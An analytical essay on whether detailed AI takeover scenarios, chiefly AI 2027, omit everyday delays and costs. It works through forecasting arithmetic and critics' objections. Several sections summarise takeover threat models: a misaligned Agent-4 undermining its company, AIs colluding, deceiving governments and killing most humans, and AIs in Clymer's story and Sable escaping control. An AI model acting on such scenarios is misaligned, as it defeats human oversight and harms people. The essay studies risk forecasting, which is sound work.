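# Everyday delays and costs left out of detailed AI catastrophe scenarios

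## What these scenarios are and what counts as friction

An AI catastrophe scenario is a story about how artificial intelligence could do lasting harm to humanity, told in enough detail that a reader can follow it from the present day to the disaster. The more ambitious ones give dates, budgets and chip counts. Many end in takeover, meaning that AI systems gain control that humans can't reverse. Before that can happen, someone in the story has to build datacentres and factories, get hold of parts, keep machines running, and get companies and governments to make decisions. All of this tends to run late in ordinary life, and some critics think the scenarios don't allow for the delays.

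### AI 2027

The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), was published on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company that automates its own research and reaches superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) by the end of 2027. In the darker of two endings, the company loses control of its AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit he runs. The other main authors were Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who forecasts chip production. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

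They wrote the story forwards, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and began again, many times. They wrote the dark ending first and later added a hopeful one, branching off from the same premises, because they also wanted to show how things might go well. The text drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (discussion games in which people play governments, companies or AIs as a situation unfolds) and comments from more than 100 people.

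The online edition of *AI 2027* gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". It is a scenario forecast, a dated story of one possible future, as close to what will happen as its authors can make it. They don't claim to foresee every period equally well. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power and test scores. AI is already speeding up AI research in the story by early 2026, but the speed-up has major effects on the timeline only from 2027. They think AI's climb past human ability that year could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than they depict. The AI Futures Project starts its own tabletop exercise in April 2027 of the story because, according to its *About Us* page, no later period feels close to a robust prediction. The story's great burst of factory building comes after that point, in 2028.

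Scenario writers go into such detail partly because vagueness irritates them. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk research podcast AXRP, Lifland complained that people talk about an AI takeover without working out what one would look like. A concrete story gives critics a particular step to object to, and it lets anyone check years later who was right. It also reaches readers who would never finish an abstract argument. Writing in detail also revealed a problem that an abstract case for slowing down might have missed. The authors tried for some time to write a good ending for a world in which making AI safe takes much longer than two or three months, but they could not come up with international politics they found believable.

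Lifland admits that adding detail makes a scenario less likely to be right. The team forced itself to choose a specific set of goals for its misaligned AI, and he recalls giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

### Plausible steps, implausible whole

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the story "a house of improbable longshots". Each development depends on the one before, so a delay anywhere pushes back everything after it. He also faults the team for ignoring the AI field's long record of delivering late.

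Probability theory supports part of this. "A and B" is never more likely than A alone, because A happens in every case where both happen. Suppose a factory has a 60% chance of opening by March and, if it does, a 70% chance of having all its machines. The chance that it opens by March with all its machines is 42% (0.6 × 0.7). Each further detail lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged. Judging "A and B" more likely than A is called the conjunction fallacy, and Marcus suspects that vivid scenarios lead readers into it.

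But the rule applies to the story exactly as written, and nobody on the team expects events to follow it exactly. Many different stories could share its ending, so how likely the ending is remains a separate question. The steps that matter are the ones the conclusion depends on. The AIs' exact goals probably aren't among them. Lifland thinks that once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, humanity has lost control whatever goals those AIs have. The dark ending does, however, depend on the AIs being misaligned.

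Marcus writes that the whole scenario fails if any one step fails. To illustrate this, he gives each of eight critical conditions a 5% chance, which makes the chance of all eight about 4 in 100 billion. He considers 5% generous, but he doesn't estimate the conditions separately, and he assumes for simplicity that they are independent. If success at one step makes the next more likely, as it would when better AI helps to build better AI, the true probability could be far higher.

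### Four kinds of document

Some of the quarrel over *AI 2027* comes from readers taking one kind of document for another.

A probabilistic forecast assigns numbers to an outcome or a date. Lifland reports that Kokotajlo still gives about a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2027, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A scenario forecast such as *AI 2027* tells one detailed story and gives no single probability for the whole, though it was published with numerical forecasts.

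Planners use scenarios to prepare for possible futures, without claiming that any of them is likely. The British government's science office, GO-Science, built the five futures in *AI Scenarios 2030* by combining six major uncertainties in different ways. It deliberately left out any response by the UK government so that officials could test policies against each future, and it expects the real future to mix elements of all five. The think tank CFG likewise describes its AI scenarios as "not predictive". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend using AGI forecasts in a similar way. They point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing how probable it is, and choose cases that are plausible, consequential and demanding.

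Another kind of scenario is the cautionary story, which is meant to alarm people into acting. Marcus reads *AI 2027* this way, as a vivid account of one nightmare, and mostly approves of the intention. The team rejects the description and says that the scenario is neither a recommendation nor an exhortation. Such disputes can't be settled by the form of a text, because the same team's *AI 2040: Plan A* also describes a future in detail, yet Kokotajlo presents it as a proposal and not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report this in their summary of an interview with him.

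How much a missing delay matters depends on the type of scenario. In a scenario forecast it is a mistake, because a forecast is meant to describe what will happen. In a planning scenario it may be a sensible choice, because the exercise should test whether people can respond to a fast-moving crisis. In a cautionary story it hardly matters, unless readers start using the story's dates to make plans.

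In the middle of 2026, the AI Futures Project announced in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it, for instance. Earlier supplements had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, but the team now concedes that it had not thought much about the question and that some members had made no such allowance. The new dates are therefore predictions of when AGI would arrive without such slowdowns, rather than of when it will actually arrive.

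### Friction

The word comes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who used it in *On War* (1832) for what separates real war from war on paper. Applied to AI scenarios, friction means the ordinary delays, costs, breakdowns and misunderstandings that make a simple plan slow or hard to carry out. Four kinds matter most:

- Logistics: parts arrive late. A fitter has put up all the cupboards in a new kitchen and can't finish, because the worktop is still in a warehouse.
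- Bureaucratic delay: a permit waits. A café is ready to open, and its owner pays six weeks' rent on an empty room until the inspector comes.
- Maintenance: machines wear out. The lift in a block of flats stops every few months, and somebody has to climb into the shaft and replace a part.
- Coordination: people must agree. Five households share a leaking roof, all five want it mended, and they spend the winter arguing over who pays.

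In practice these run together. The lift mechanic may be waiting for a part, and the part may be waiting for customs.

Friction, such as late parts and slow permits, is much duller than the shocks that critics of *AI 2027* often bring up, but it is close to certain, so an author has less excuse for leaving it out. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from a series in which individuals at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give their own views, lists shocks such as tariffs on chips, a major terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan and the exposure of a leading chief executive as a criminal, any one of which might never happen.

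Friction can slow an AI company or the government trying to control it. The company's datacentre may be held up because an electrical transformer arrives late. But the company gains time if a regulator needs four months to hire engineers, or if a cabinet can't decide who may order a shutdown. Adding friction to a story could therefore make its ending more or less likely, depending on whom it slows most.

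### Mode, median and mean

Delays can also make the most likely date a poor guide to when something will happen. Suppose the kitchen fitter looks back over ten jobs. Four took 4 weeks, and the others took 5, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 24 weeks. The mode, or most common result, is 4 weeks. The median, with half the jobs on either side, is 6 weeks, and the mean, the total divided by the number of jobs, is 8. On this record, a fitter who promises 4 weeks will be late six times out of ten.

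The three numbers differ because the distribution is skewed. Hardly anything can bring a four-week job down to one week, while a single lost worktop can add months. The MIRI essayist sees the same lopsidedness in AI: some surprises would speed things up, but not by as much as others could slow them down. (People who forecast AGI seldom quote a mean. If there is any real chance that it never arrives, the mean date has no finite value.)

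The problem grows when an author strings many steps together. A modal path is a story built by taking the single most likely outcome at each step, so if the most likely outcome is always that nothing goes wrong, the story contains no setbacks. The MIRI essayist finds *AI 2027* "unrealistically smooth" and blames its step-by-step method. Lifland was already aware of the problem. He gives the example of a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event. An author who asks only what is most likely will leave it out every month, but the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is about 63% if the months are independent. The team tried to correct for this by including some strange events, though Lifland thinks it probably didn't include enough.

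Adding together the typical length of every stage also usually gives too early a date. Lifland's median for AI that can take over all of a company's coding is 2032, and his median for AGI is 2035. Those dates are three years apart, but his median for the time between the two milestones is only about a year and a quarter. Both stages have a long tail of slow outcomes, which makes the median for the total later than the sum of the medians.

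The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' mode for AGI, the year they thought most likely. Their medians at publication were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when drafting began and moved later before the launch. The team kept the story's timeline, partly because 2027 was still his most likely year and partly because changing it would have been annoying, as Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than the team expected but one they couldn't rule out.

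Many readers missed this, as did several newspapers that compared the old mode with new medians in the winter of 2025–26 and reported a large shift to later dates. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland says that his and Kokotajlo's most likely year is still around 2028 or 2029.

A forecaster's median date can be later than the mode even if the forecaster hasn't counted friction. Lifland set his 2025 dates later than his model's output because the model might be wrong or incomplete. That was a general adjustment, and it didn't separately estimate delays from permits or late parts.

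People who agree that the story runs too fast also disagree about what follows. Marcus concludes that humanity has years more to prepare, perhaps decades, and wants to use that time to develop safer kinds of AI. The MIRI essayist still thinks humans will most likely lose control in 2028, and wants a hard push to slow AI down. We therefore need evidence on whether the scenarios really omit friction and whether including it would change what anyone should do.

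## What the scenarios include, waive and leave out

*AI 2027* includes quite a lot of friction, such as scarce chips, slow procurement, security clearances and a divided committee, although critics sometimes treat it as having none. But a delay can appear in a story without holding anything up. Going step by step through the darker ending, which the team calls the race ending, helps show how much each delay slows events.

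### The race ending as a chain of steps

1. OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, gets the chips and datacentres it wants through 2027.
2. Its AI takes over coding in March 2027. By September a system named Agent-4 does AI research better than any human.
3. In October a whistleblower leaks evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company. A joint committee of company and government votes 6–4 to keep using it.
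4. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. By the end of the year Agent-5 is advising senior officials, and in 2028 it moves into the economy and the armed forces.
5. America and China set up special economic zones full of new factories, which turn out a million robots a month by the end of 2028.
6. In 2029 the two countries replace their AIs with a joint successor. It is supposed to serve both peoples, but it serves the AIs that designed it.
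7. In 2030 the AI finds the remaining humans in its way and kills almost all of them.

A step is load-bearing if the conclusion no longer follows without it. Steps 1 to 4 clearly qualify, but it is less clear that the factories do. *AI 2027* says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future, and the zones don't exist yet by then. According to a note in the scenario, Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, because it would lose almost nothing by starting on space a few years late. Eli Lifland said something similar on AXRP, that the AIs are in no rush and want to be nearly certain they could survive on their own before they act. A three-year delay in building the factories might therefore only delay the killing by three years.

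That depends on what people do with the three years. In December 2027 Agent-5 decides against an open coup because humans could probably still shut it down. Slower factories would keep that option open longer and so delay a complete takeover. But in the story nobody tries to shut it down, and people trust the AI more with each week that passes without trouble. The delay would therefore help only if something happened in the extra time to change their minds.

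### Sorting the frictions

In the table below, "modelled" means the friction changes the timing or outcome of a later event in the story. "Mentioned" means it comes up but no later event depends on it. "Waived" means the team gives a reason why it stops applying. "Absent" means neither the race ending nor its notes deal with it.

| Treatment | Friction | In the race ending | Whom it slows, or would slow |
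|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled | Too little computing power for experiments | Very fast AI coders speed up research on algorithms only fourfold | OpenBrain |
| Modelled | Bottlenecks in chip production | The world's AI computing power grows 2.25-fold a year, and no faster | Every AI company |
| Modelled | China's shortage of chips | China's leading project goes at half OpenBrain's pace | China |
| Modelled | Slow lawmakers and courts | Only the White House could stop OpenBrain in time | People trying to control AI |
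| Mentioned | Pentagon procurement | Integration is slow, but OpenBrain's research doesn't wait for it | The US military |
| Mentioned | Security clearances | Due within two months, and most staff get them in time | OpenBrain, slightly |
| Mentioned | Drug approval | Faster than ever, yet still "excruciatingly slow" | Patients and drug makers |
| Waived | Permits and other red tape | Special economic zones lift them | The robot build-up |
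| Waived | Factory conversion and unskilled workers | AI plans the work and instructs each worker | The robot build-up |
| Waived | Coordination among AIs | Hundreds of thousands of copies share one memory | The AIs |
| Absent | Time needed to create the zones | No law, land purchase or lawsuit appears | The robot build-up |
| Absent | Repairs and spare parts | Nothing in the new factories breaks down | The robot build-up |

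### Where the team did the arithmetic

The most careful treatment of delay concerns AI research itself. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, suppose that an AI coder as good as the best humans, but faster and available in many copies, would make the coding part of research about a hundred times faster. They expect this to make research on algorithms only about five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and choose what to try next.

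A simplified example shows how waiting can cancel most of the gain from faster coding. A researcher spends eight days writing code and two days waiting for an experiment. If AI writes the code a hundred times faster, the eight days shrink to about two hours, but the two days of waiting remain. The whole job takes just over two days instead of ten, so it goes nearly five times faster.

The story uses a slightly lower figure, a fourfold speed-up in March 2027. Overall progress only doubles, because better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The rest comes from extra computing power, which AI coders can't supply. The same limit applies in September, when 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times faster than a person, speed up the research only about 50-fold.

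The forecast of chip supply also includes ordinary friction of the kind critics say the scenario lacks. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) identifies two bottlenecks: advanced packaging, which connects a chip's processor to its memory, and the fast memory itself. He expects factories to double their capacity for both each year, but lowers the growth rate to about 1.65-fold because newer chips are harder to make, more of them come out faulty and production lines have to change over. With chips also getting about 1.35 times more efficient each year, total computing power grows roughly 2.25-fold. Dean estimates that the chips would need about 62 gigawatts of power worldwide in 2027, but only packaging and memory limit growth in his production model.

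Even with careful modelling, the dates are sensitive to small errors because AI has to do so much work in 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that human researchers, without AI help or extra computing power, would need about 4 years to get from the AI coder to an AI that matches the best human researchers (with a 15% chance that there is no gap). They would need another 19 years to reach an AI far better than those researchers, and another 95 to reach general superintelligence. In the story, all of this happens between March and December. If AI sped up research by half as much at every stage, those nine months would become eighteen.

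A model can include a friction but make it too small. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's previous model did, largely because the team now expects AI to speed up the work less before that point.

Not every number in the supplements shaped the story. Lifland said on AXRP that the team could easily adjust the computing figures after writing a draft, but moving the arrival of superhuman AI by a year, or halving the speed of what followed, would have required a lot of rewriting. The forecasts for those parts came late and mainly explained reasoning already in the text.

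### Delays that hold nothing up

In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon expands its work with OpenBrain in late 2026, and bureaucracy slows the integration but not OpenBrain's research. A note specifies a type of contract that avoids many of the usual procurement rules and carries a high priority rating, though the team chose it for the sake of concreteness and isn't at all confident in the choice.

In May 2027 the contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to have a security clearance within two months. The government hurries the clearances through, and AI does so much of the work by then that losing some staff barely slows the research. But the company loses some of the people most likely to object to it, because it sidelines or fires employees sympathetic to AI safety for fear that they might blow the whistle.

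Drug approval matters less, because no other event in the ending has to wait for a new medicine. In 2028 new medicines arrive every week, and the American regulator reviews them at record speed, though this still feels painfully slow.

### The zones, and who fixes the robots

The physical build-up begins when the American and Chinese AIs each convince their own side that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both governments create zones where AI acts as central planner and red tape no longer applies. Workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for the high pay, and Agent-5 guides them through the construction over phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories.

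Much of the detail about logistics is in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, which describes a similar build-up. *AI 2027* states there that the bottleneck is physical, since somebody has to buy, assemble and move the equipment. America builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. To reach a million, AIs stay on the phone to every supplier, track every part and watch every worker through a camera. The million covers all the new kinds of robot, including driverless vehicles and assembly-line machines. For comparison, Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

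The team thinks a fully automated zone economy could double in about a year. One of its reference points is Tesla's Shanghai factory, which probably weighs well under a million tons and produces about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so perhaps a robot factory could also produce its own weight in less than a year. But much of the cars' weight arrives at the factory as steel, batteries and finished parts, and an economy that copies itself also has to copy the steelworks and battery plants. The team accepts that the zones would at first depend on human mines and outside shipments, and expects superintelligent AIs to find new mines before those supplies ran short.

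None of this mentions repairs. The notes cover raw materials, energy and mining robots, but not worn bearings or robots standing idle while they wait for a part. If a robot lasts two years, then once the zones have 12 million of them, they need half a million new ones a month just to keep the number steady, which is half the output at the end of 2028. Replacing them would slow the build-up but not stop it. The omission also leaves open how soon the AI could do without human mechanics.

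The joint AI of 2029 also requires both countries to replace the chips that run their old AIs, a large logistics job that the race ending covers in a sentence. Dean expects the world to have the equivalent of 100 million H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) by the end of 2027, and to make 60 million in that year. At that rate, replacing the whole stock would take 20 months. In the hopeful ending, the team allows several months for a similar replacement. AI-run factories might be able to work that fast by 2029, and a slower replacement may not change much, because the two AIs have already made their own deal.

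### Clymer's story and Sable

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project, which offers $2,500 for good alternatives to its own scenario, lists Clymer's as one that would have qualified. As in *AI 2027*, a company automates its AI research and loses control of the result. Clymer's AI sets off a war and a pandemic instead of waiting years for people to hand over the economy, then builds up its own industry from sites it has prepared with human helpers.

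War gets rid of permits and committees because the institutions behind them stop working, but it also closes ports and cuts off suppliers. The AI in *AI 2027* keeps the world's supply chains running and uses them until it has its own, while Clymer's AI has only its stockpiles and what its helpers can make. Late parts and broken machines would delay the AI in *AI 2027*, which can wait, but they are a bigger threat to Clymer's plot because they could give the surviving humans time to regroup.

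The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, contains another version, in which an AI called Sable escapes its company's control while it still needs people to keep the power on. This need for human labour is a real constraint on Sable, and how it escapes that constraint is central to the plot. Sable gets money and works through humans, many of whom don't know what they are working for. It then causes a pandemic that leaves the world short of workers, and people bring in more AI and robots to fill the gaps.

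Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is much easier to predict than the route to it, and they don't present the Sable story as a forecast. Leaving out a permit therefore does little damage to their argument. An obstacle that blocked every route would damage it, but a reader can't find one by checking a single story.

### Are there too few surprises?

In a MIRI essay, Max Harms calls *AI 2027* unrealistically smooth. The scenario's race ending does seem to contain plenty of trouble: China steals Agent-2, a memo leaks, Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause and OpenBrain's staff protest.

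None of these noticeably delays OpenBrain. After the theft, it cuts many of its datacentres' outside connections, with what the team calls a "relatively low penalty to progress". Losing staff over the clearances does it only some harm. The leaked memo leads to a new committee, some quick fixes and a vote to carry on. China's project runs at half speed because it lacks chips, but OpenBrain's schedule never slips, so Harms is right about the smoothness, at least for the company that matters most.

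The team's own figures also support his view that surprises would slow events down more than they sped them up. Assuming the AI coder arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the story. Their 80% range runs from June 2027, ten months before the median, to after 2100, more than seventy years after it. That lopsided range reflects only uncertainty about AI research, not delays from wars or late transformer deliveries.

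The story's speed counts in its favour, because it leaves fewer months for something to go wrong. At Lifland's illustrative rate of 3% a month, the chance of at least one extraordinary event between March and December 2027 is about 24%. The rate would probably be higher in a year when AI overturns great-power politics, which would make nine smooth months less likely.

Lifland pointed out on AXRP that any particular strange event is very unlikely, so including more of them gives critics something to mock. A single story can't easily avoid this problem. A better way to learn how much surprises matter would be to write several versions, each with a different setback in a different month, and see which still end in takeover.

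### Would institutions slow a superintelligence?

Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, objects that even a superintelligence would have to deal with human institutions. It might design a factory in an afternoon and then wait months for a planning office to start reviewing the application.

Scott Alexander addresses this kind of objection in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He separates limits on AI research, such as scarce chips, from limits on AI's use, such as building times and regulations. If both apply in full, each small gain in AI's intelligence automates a little more of the economy, which helps make AI a little smarter again, and the process takes decades. The AI 2027 team thinks better algorithms can make up for much of the chip shortage. In their scenario, AI therefore becomes superintelligent in about a year, inside datacentres, before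 it needs new factories or permits. By the time it has to deal with institutions, it is already better than people at politics.

Alexander expects investors to provide the money. He expects governments to help because a country growing at 25% a year could not risk holding back while its rival grew at 50%. AI companies could buy the factories outright, since in 2025 OpenAI was worth more than every American carmaker except Tesla combined.

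Alexander's historical example is Willow Run, the bomber plant that Ford built for the US government in the Second World War. Three years after the government's request, it was producing a bomber an hour. Alexander attributes the speed to almost unlimited money and official support, talented managers and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. The other forecasters think superintelligent AI could do in one year what wartime managers did in three, but Alexander is sceptical. A note in *AI 2027* puts the conversion at about five times wartime speed, which would cut Willow Run's three years to roughly seven months. The team calls this a reasonable but very uncertain guess.

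Willow Run shows that a government in a hurry will clear obstacles, but it is weaker evidence for the speed of the robot factories. Ford was making the B-24, which another company had already designed and flown, whereas the zones make machines generations ahead of anything in use. The team expects simulation to save a lot of testing, but accepts that new robots would still need some real-world experience.

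The zones don't resolve Romero's objection either. Alexander concedes that not everything can happen inside them, and that the first stage may have to use existing car factories in ordinary cities. Even later, ore has to come from mines and parts from suppliers outside the zones, where the usual rules and queues still apply. Creating the zones in America would probably involve Congress, several states and lawsuits, yet in the race ending they appear without any of this. A president facing what looks like an arms race might push them through in weeks, but the factory dates depend on that political assumption.

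Slow institutions also hold back people who want to stop OpenBrain, and *AI 2027* includes these delays in full. In a note, it dismisses Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed to step in. Rival companies ask for regulation in July 2027, but they are too late. Britain's AI Security Institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain takes "deployment" to mean public release and keeps its best models in-house. Alexander concludes that at this pace there would be no time for safety legislation, and that the outcome would depend on a few people inside the companies.

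The committee that votes on Agent-4 is, if anything, unrealistically quick. The leak, the committee's founding, the briefings and the vote all happen within about a month, while a real committee might need three months to agree on its members. Romero is right that institutions would slow things down, but a longer delay at this point would help Agent-4, because OpenBrain keeps using it in the meantime and it makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

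### Does only one side get the new powers?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published a response to *AI 2027* in July 2025. He objects that the leading AI becomes enormously more powerful in the story while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. In the scenario, there are cures for most diseases by 2029, and a year later a pandemic kills nearly everyone. Buterin argues that a world with such medicine should be far better at detecting and blocking a new disease, and that its computers should be much harder to break into. He wants defensive technology to spread widely, so that safety doesn't depend on one trusted group staying ahead.

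The story's numbers partly support him. In August 2027 OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power and American companies as a whole have 70%, so OpenBrain's American competitors and other US owners hold about half the world's total. The competitors release strong AIs in July and fail to get the regulations they want, and after that they play no part in the race ending. Nobody uses those chips to check Agent-5's work or to build defences that Agent-5 didn't design.

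Part of the team's answer is that freely available AI would be too weak to stop a superintelligence. In 2025 Alexander assumed that it would stay a year or two behind the leaders. If the jump to superintelligence takes only that long, the free models at the end of it are only somewhat better than the best of 2025. The other part is that people would depend for protection on the AI that threatens them. By 2029 they rely on it for their medicine, weapons and computer security. China's AI is the only other party that understands what Agent-5 is doing, and the two have agreed to support each other against the humans. Lifland, who thinks humanity has lost control by this stage anyway, told AXRP that the pandemic is just the mechanism the team happened to specify.

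These answers are strong if the jump is fast and one company stays well ahead. If research is delayed enough that several companies reach similar abilities within months of each other, Buterin's defenders have capable AIs of their own. They would still face delays and costs, because someone has to manufacture better air filters, pay for them and install them in a great many buildings before they protect people. Slow procurement would use up the extra time that slower AI research gave them to do this.

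## The arithmetic of long chains of events

Critics of detailed scenarios often confuse two errors. Extra detail makes readers overestimate the chance that the events will happen at all, and leaving out delays makes them expect the events too soon. Psychologists have run experiments on both.

Correcting a scenario's dates by adding specific delays can make the whole story less likely. Suppose a scenario has a datacentre opening in March. A critic points out that electrical transformers often arrive late, so the author adds a late transformer and moves the opening to July. July may well be a better guess than March. But the new version comes true only if the transformer is late and delays the opening by about four months, whereas the actual delay might come from a permit or last a year. Adding twenty realistic setbacks makes the story more lifelike but less likely to happen as written.

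An author can account for friction better by giving a range of dates and outcomes alongside the story. The text can keep the March opening and add that the datacentre has a 30% chance of opening by March, 50% by July and 80% by the following January, with a 5% chance that it never opens. Those numbers allow for problems with transformers, permits and everything else, so the author doesn't have to guess which will cause a delay.

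### Six steps in a row

The correction can be large even without a major setback. If a project has six back-to-back steps and each most likely takes two months, the modal path lasts 12 months.

Now let the steps vary. Assume that each duration follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A step can then never take less than no time, but it can run very late. If μ is the centre of the bell curve and σ is its width, then:

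- mode = e^(μ − σ²)
- median = e^μ
- mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

With a mode of 2 months and σ = 0.8, μ is ln 2 + 0.64, or about 1.33. Each step then has a median of 3.8 months and a mean of 5.2. Adding the means gives an average of about 31 months for the whole project. The project's median can't be found by adding the step medians, because the distributions are skewed, but by a standard approximation it is about 29 months. The chance of finishing within the planned 12 months is below 1%.

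The answer depends heavily on σ, and 0.8 is only an illustration. With σ = 0.4 the average total would be about 15 months. Correcting a real schedule this way requires records of how much similar steps have varied.

The same thing happens with costs. *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, gives the example of a programme to buy 32 drones. The most likely costs of all the components add up to $2.47 billion, but a simulation that lets each cost vary shows that this budget has only about a 15% chance of being enough. An 80% chance would require $2.79 billion.

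So far the six steps have been independent, meaning that a slow first step doesn't change the odds that the next will be slow. Real delays often share a cause, such as an inexperienced contractor or a technology that isn't ready. The table compares independent steps with the opposite extreme, in which all six are equally fast or slow.

| Six-step project | Independent steps | Steps that move together |
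|---|---|---|
| Most likely total | About 25 months | 12 months |
| Median total | About 29 months | About 23 months |
| Mean total | About 31 months | About 31 months |
| Chance of finishing within 12 months | Below 1% | 21% |
| Chance of taking more than 60 months | About 3% | 11% |

Correlation doesn't change the mean, but it makes both very early and very late finishes more likely. It also partly justifies the 12-month plan, because 12 months is the most likely total if the steps are perfectly correlated. GAO found a milder effect in a simulated house-building project. Adding a strong correlation between related trades moved the median finish by only a day, but the date with an 80% chance of being met became a working week later.

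An author who assumes independence can also gain false confidence by dividing a project into smaller pieces, because those that finish early then tend to offset those that finish late. According to *An Overview of Correlation*, a paper on project costs, the costs of large, complex projects have varied more widely than this approach implies and tended to overrun.

The stages of AI research in *AI 2027* would probably speed up or slow down together. If experiments matter more than the scenario assumes, they will slow the work at every stage. This makes both a very fast and a very slow climb to superintelligence more plausible than if the stages were independent.

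### Waiting for the slowest

Some delays happen because a project needs several things to be ready at the same time. A datacentre might need chips, a transformer, cooling equipment, a grid connection and trained staff before it can open. If each has an 80% chance of being on time, independently of the rest, the chance that all five are on time is 0.8⁵, or 33%. For an 80% chance of opening on schedule, each would need about a 96% chance of being on time.

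GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* describes a worse case, a Coast Guard ship whose preliminary delivery depended on 57 converging lines of work. Even if the lines had been independent and each had a 99% chance of being on time, the chance of all 57 being on time would have been only 56%. The programme had 3,920 activities left and had identified only one risk.

Inputs are more likely to all arrive on time if their delays share a cause. Suppose each of the datacentre's five inputs has an 80% chance of arriving on time, and there is a 10% chance of a port strike that delays all of them. Each input must then have an 89% chance of arriving on time when there is no strike. The chance that all five arrive on time is 50%, compared with 33% if the delays were independent. If the five are always on time together or late together, that chance rises to 80%, but the chance that all five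 are late is 20%, compared with 0.03% if the delays were independent.

A rich company can also buy its way out of some of this. If it orders every input from two independent suppliers and needs only one of them to deliver, each input becomes 96% reliable and the datacentre has an 82% chance of opening on time. This supports Scott Alexander's view that nearly unlimited money can buy speed, as long as the spare supplier doesn't depend on the same port. (Money can't buy a second planning office.)

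### Multiplying a scenario away

Gary Marcus's calculation for *AI 2027* uses eight independent conditions, each with a 5% probability. It covers only whether the steps happen, not when. Marcus concludes from the tiny result that the ending has practically no chance of happening within a decade, and he thinks he is much more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

That conclusion goes beyond the calculation, which covers only one route to the ending. The result also changes if the conditions aren't independent. If the first has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have come true, the answer is about 1 in 2,600, ten million times his 4 in 100 billion. Both figures are illustrations, not measurements of the risk.

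Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, made a more careful attempt. They entered it in a contest run by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) splits the question into ten conditions. It defines "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which it sets at $25 an hour.

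| Condition | Estimate, given the earlier ones | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | Fast progress, but not there yet |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | Unsettled |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Much cheaper for a given ability, but no AGI to price |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | Far off |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | Growing, but nobody knows how much AGI would need |
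| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Not derailed |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | Not derailed |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | Not derailed |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | Not derailed |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | Not derailed |

The product is 0.4%.

The five possible derailments are the easiest to check, but checking them reveals little so far. If those risks were spread evenly over 20 years, the paper's numbers would imply an 84% chance of getting through the first three and a half years without a derailment. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expect war and regulation to become more likely as AGI gets closer, so a quiet start is even weaker evidence.

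The evidence on the technical conditions is mixed. AI has advanced quickly in software and mathematics since 2023, which supports a probability above 60% for the algorithms. Physical machines have advanced more slowly. The paper's main historical warning is self-driving cars, which their makers kept promising within a few years. In 2025 Marcus still found them in only about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities. Humanoid robots were also rare that year.

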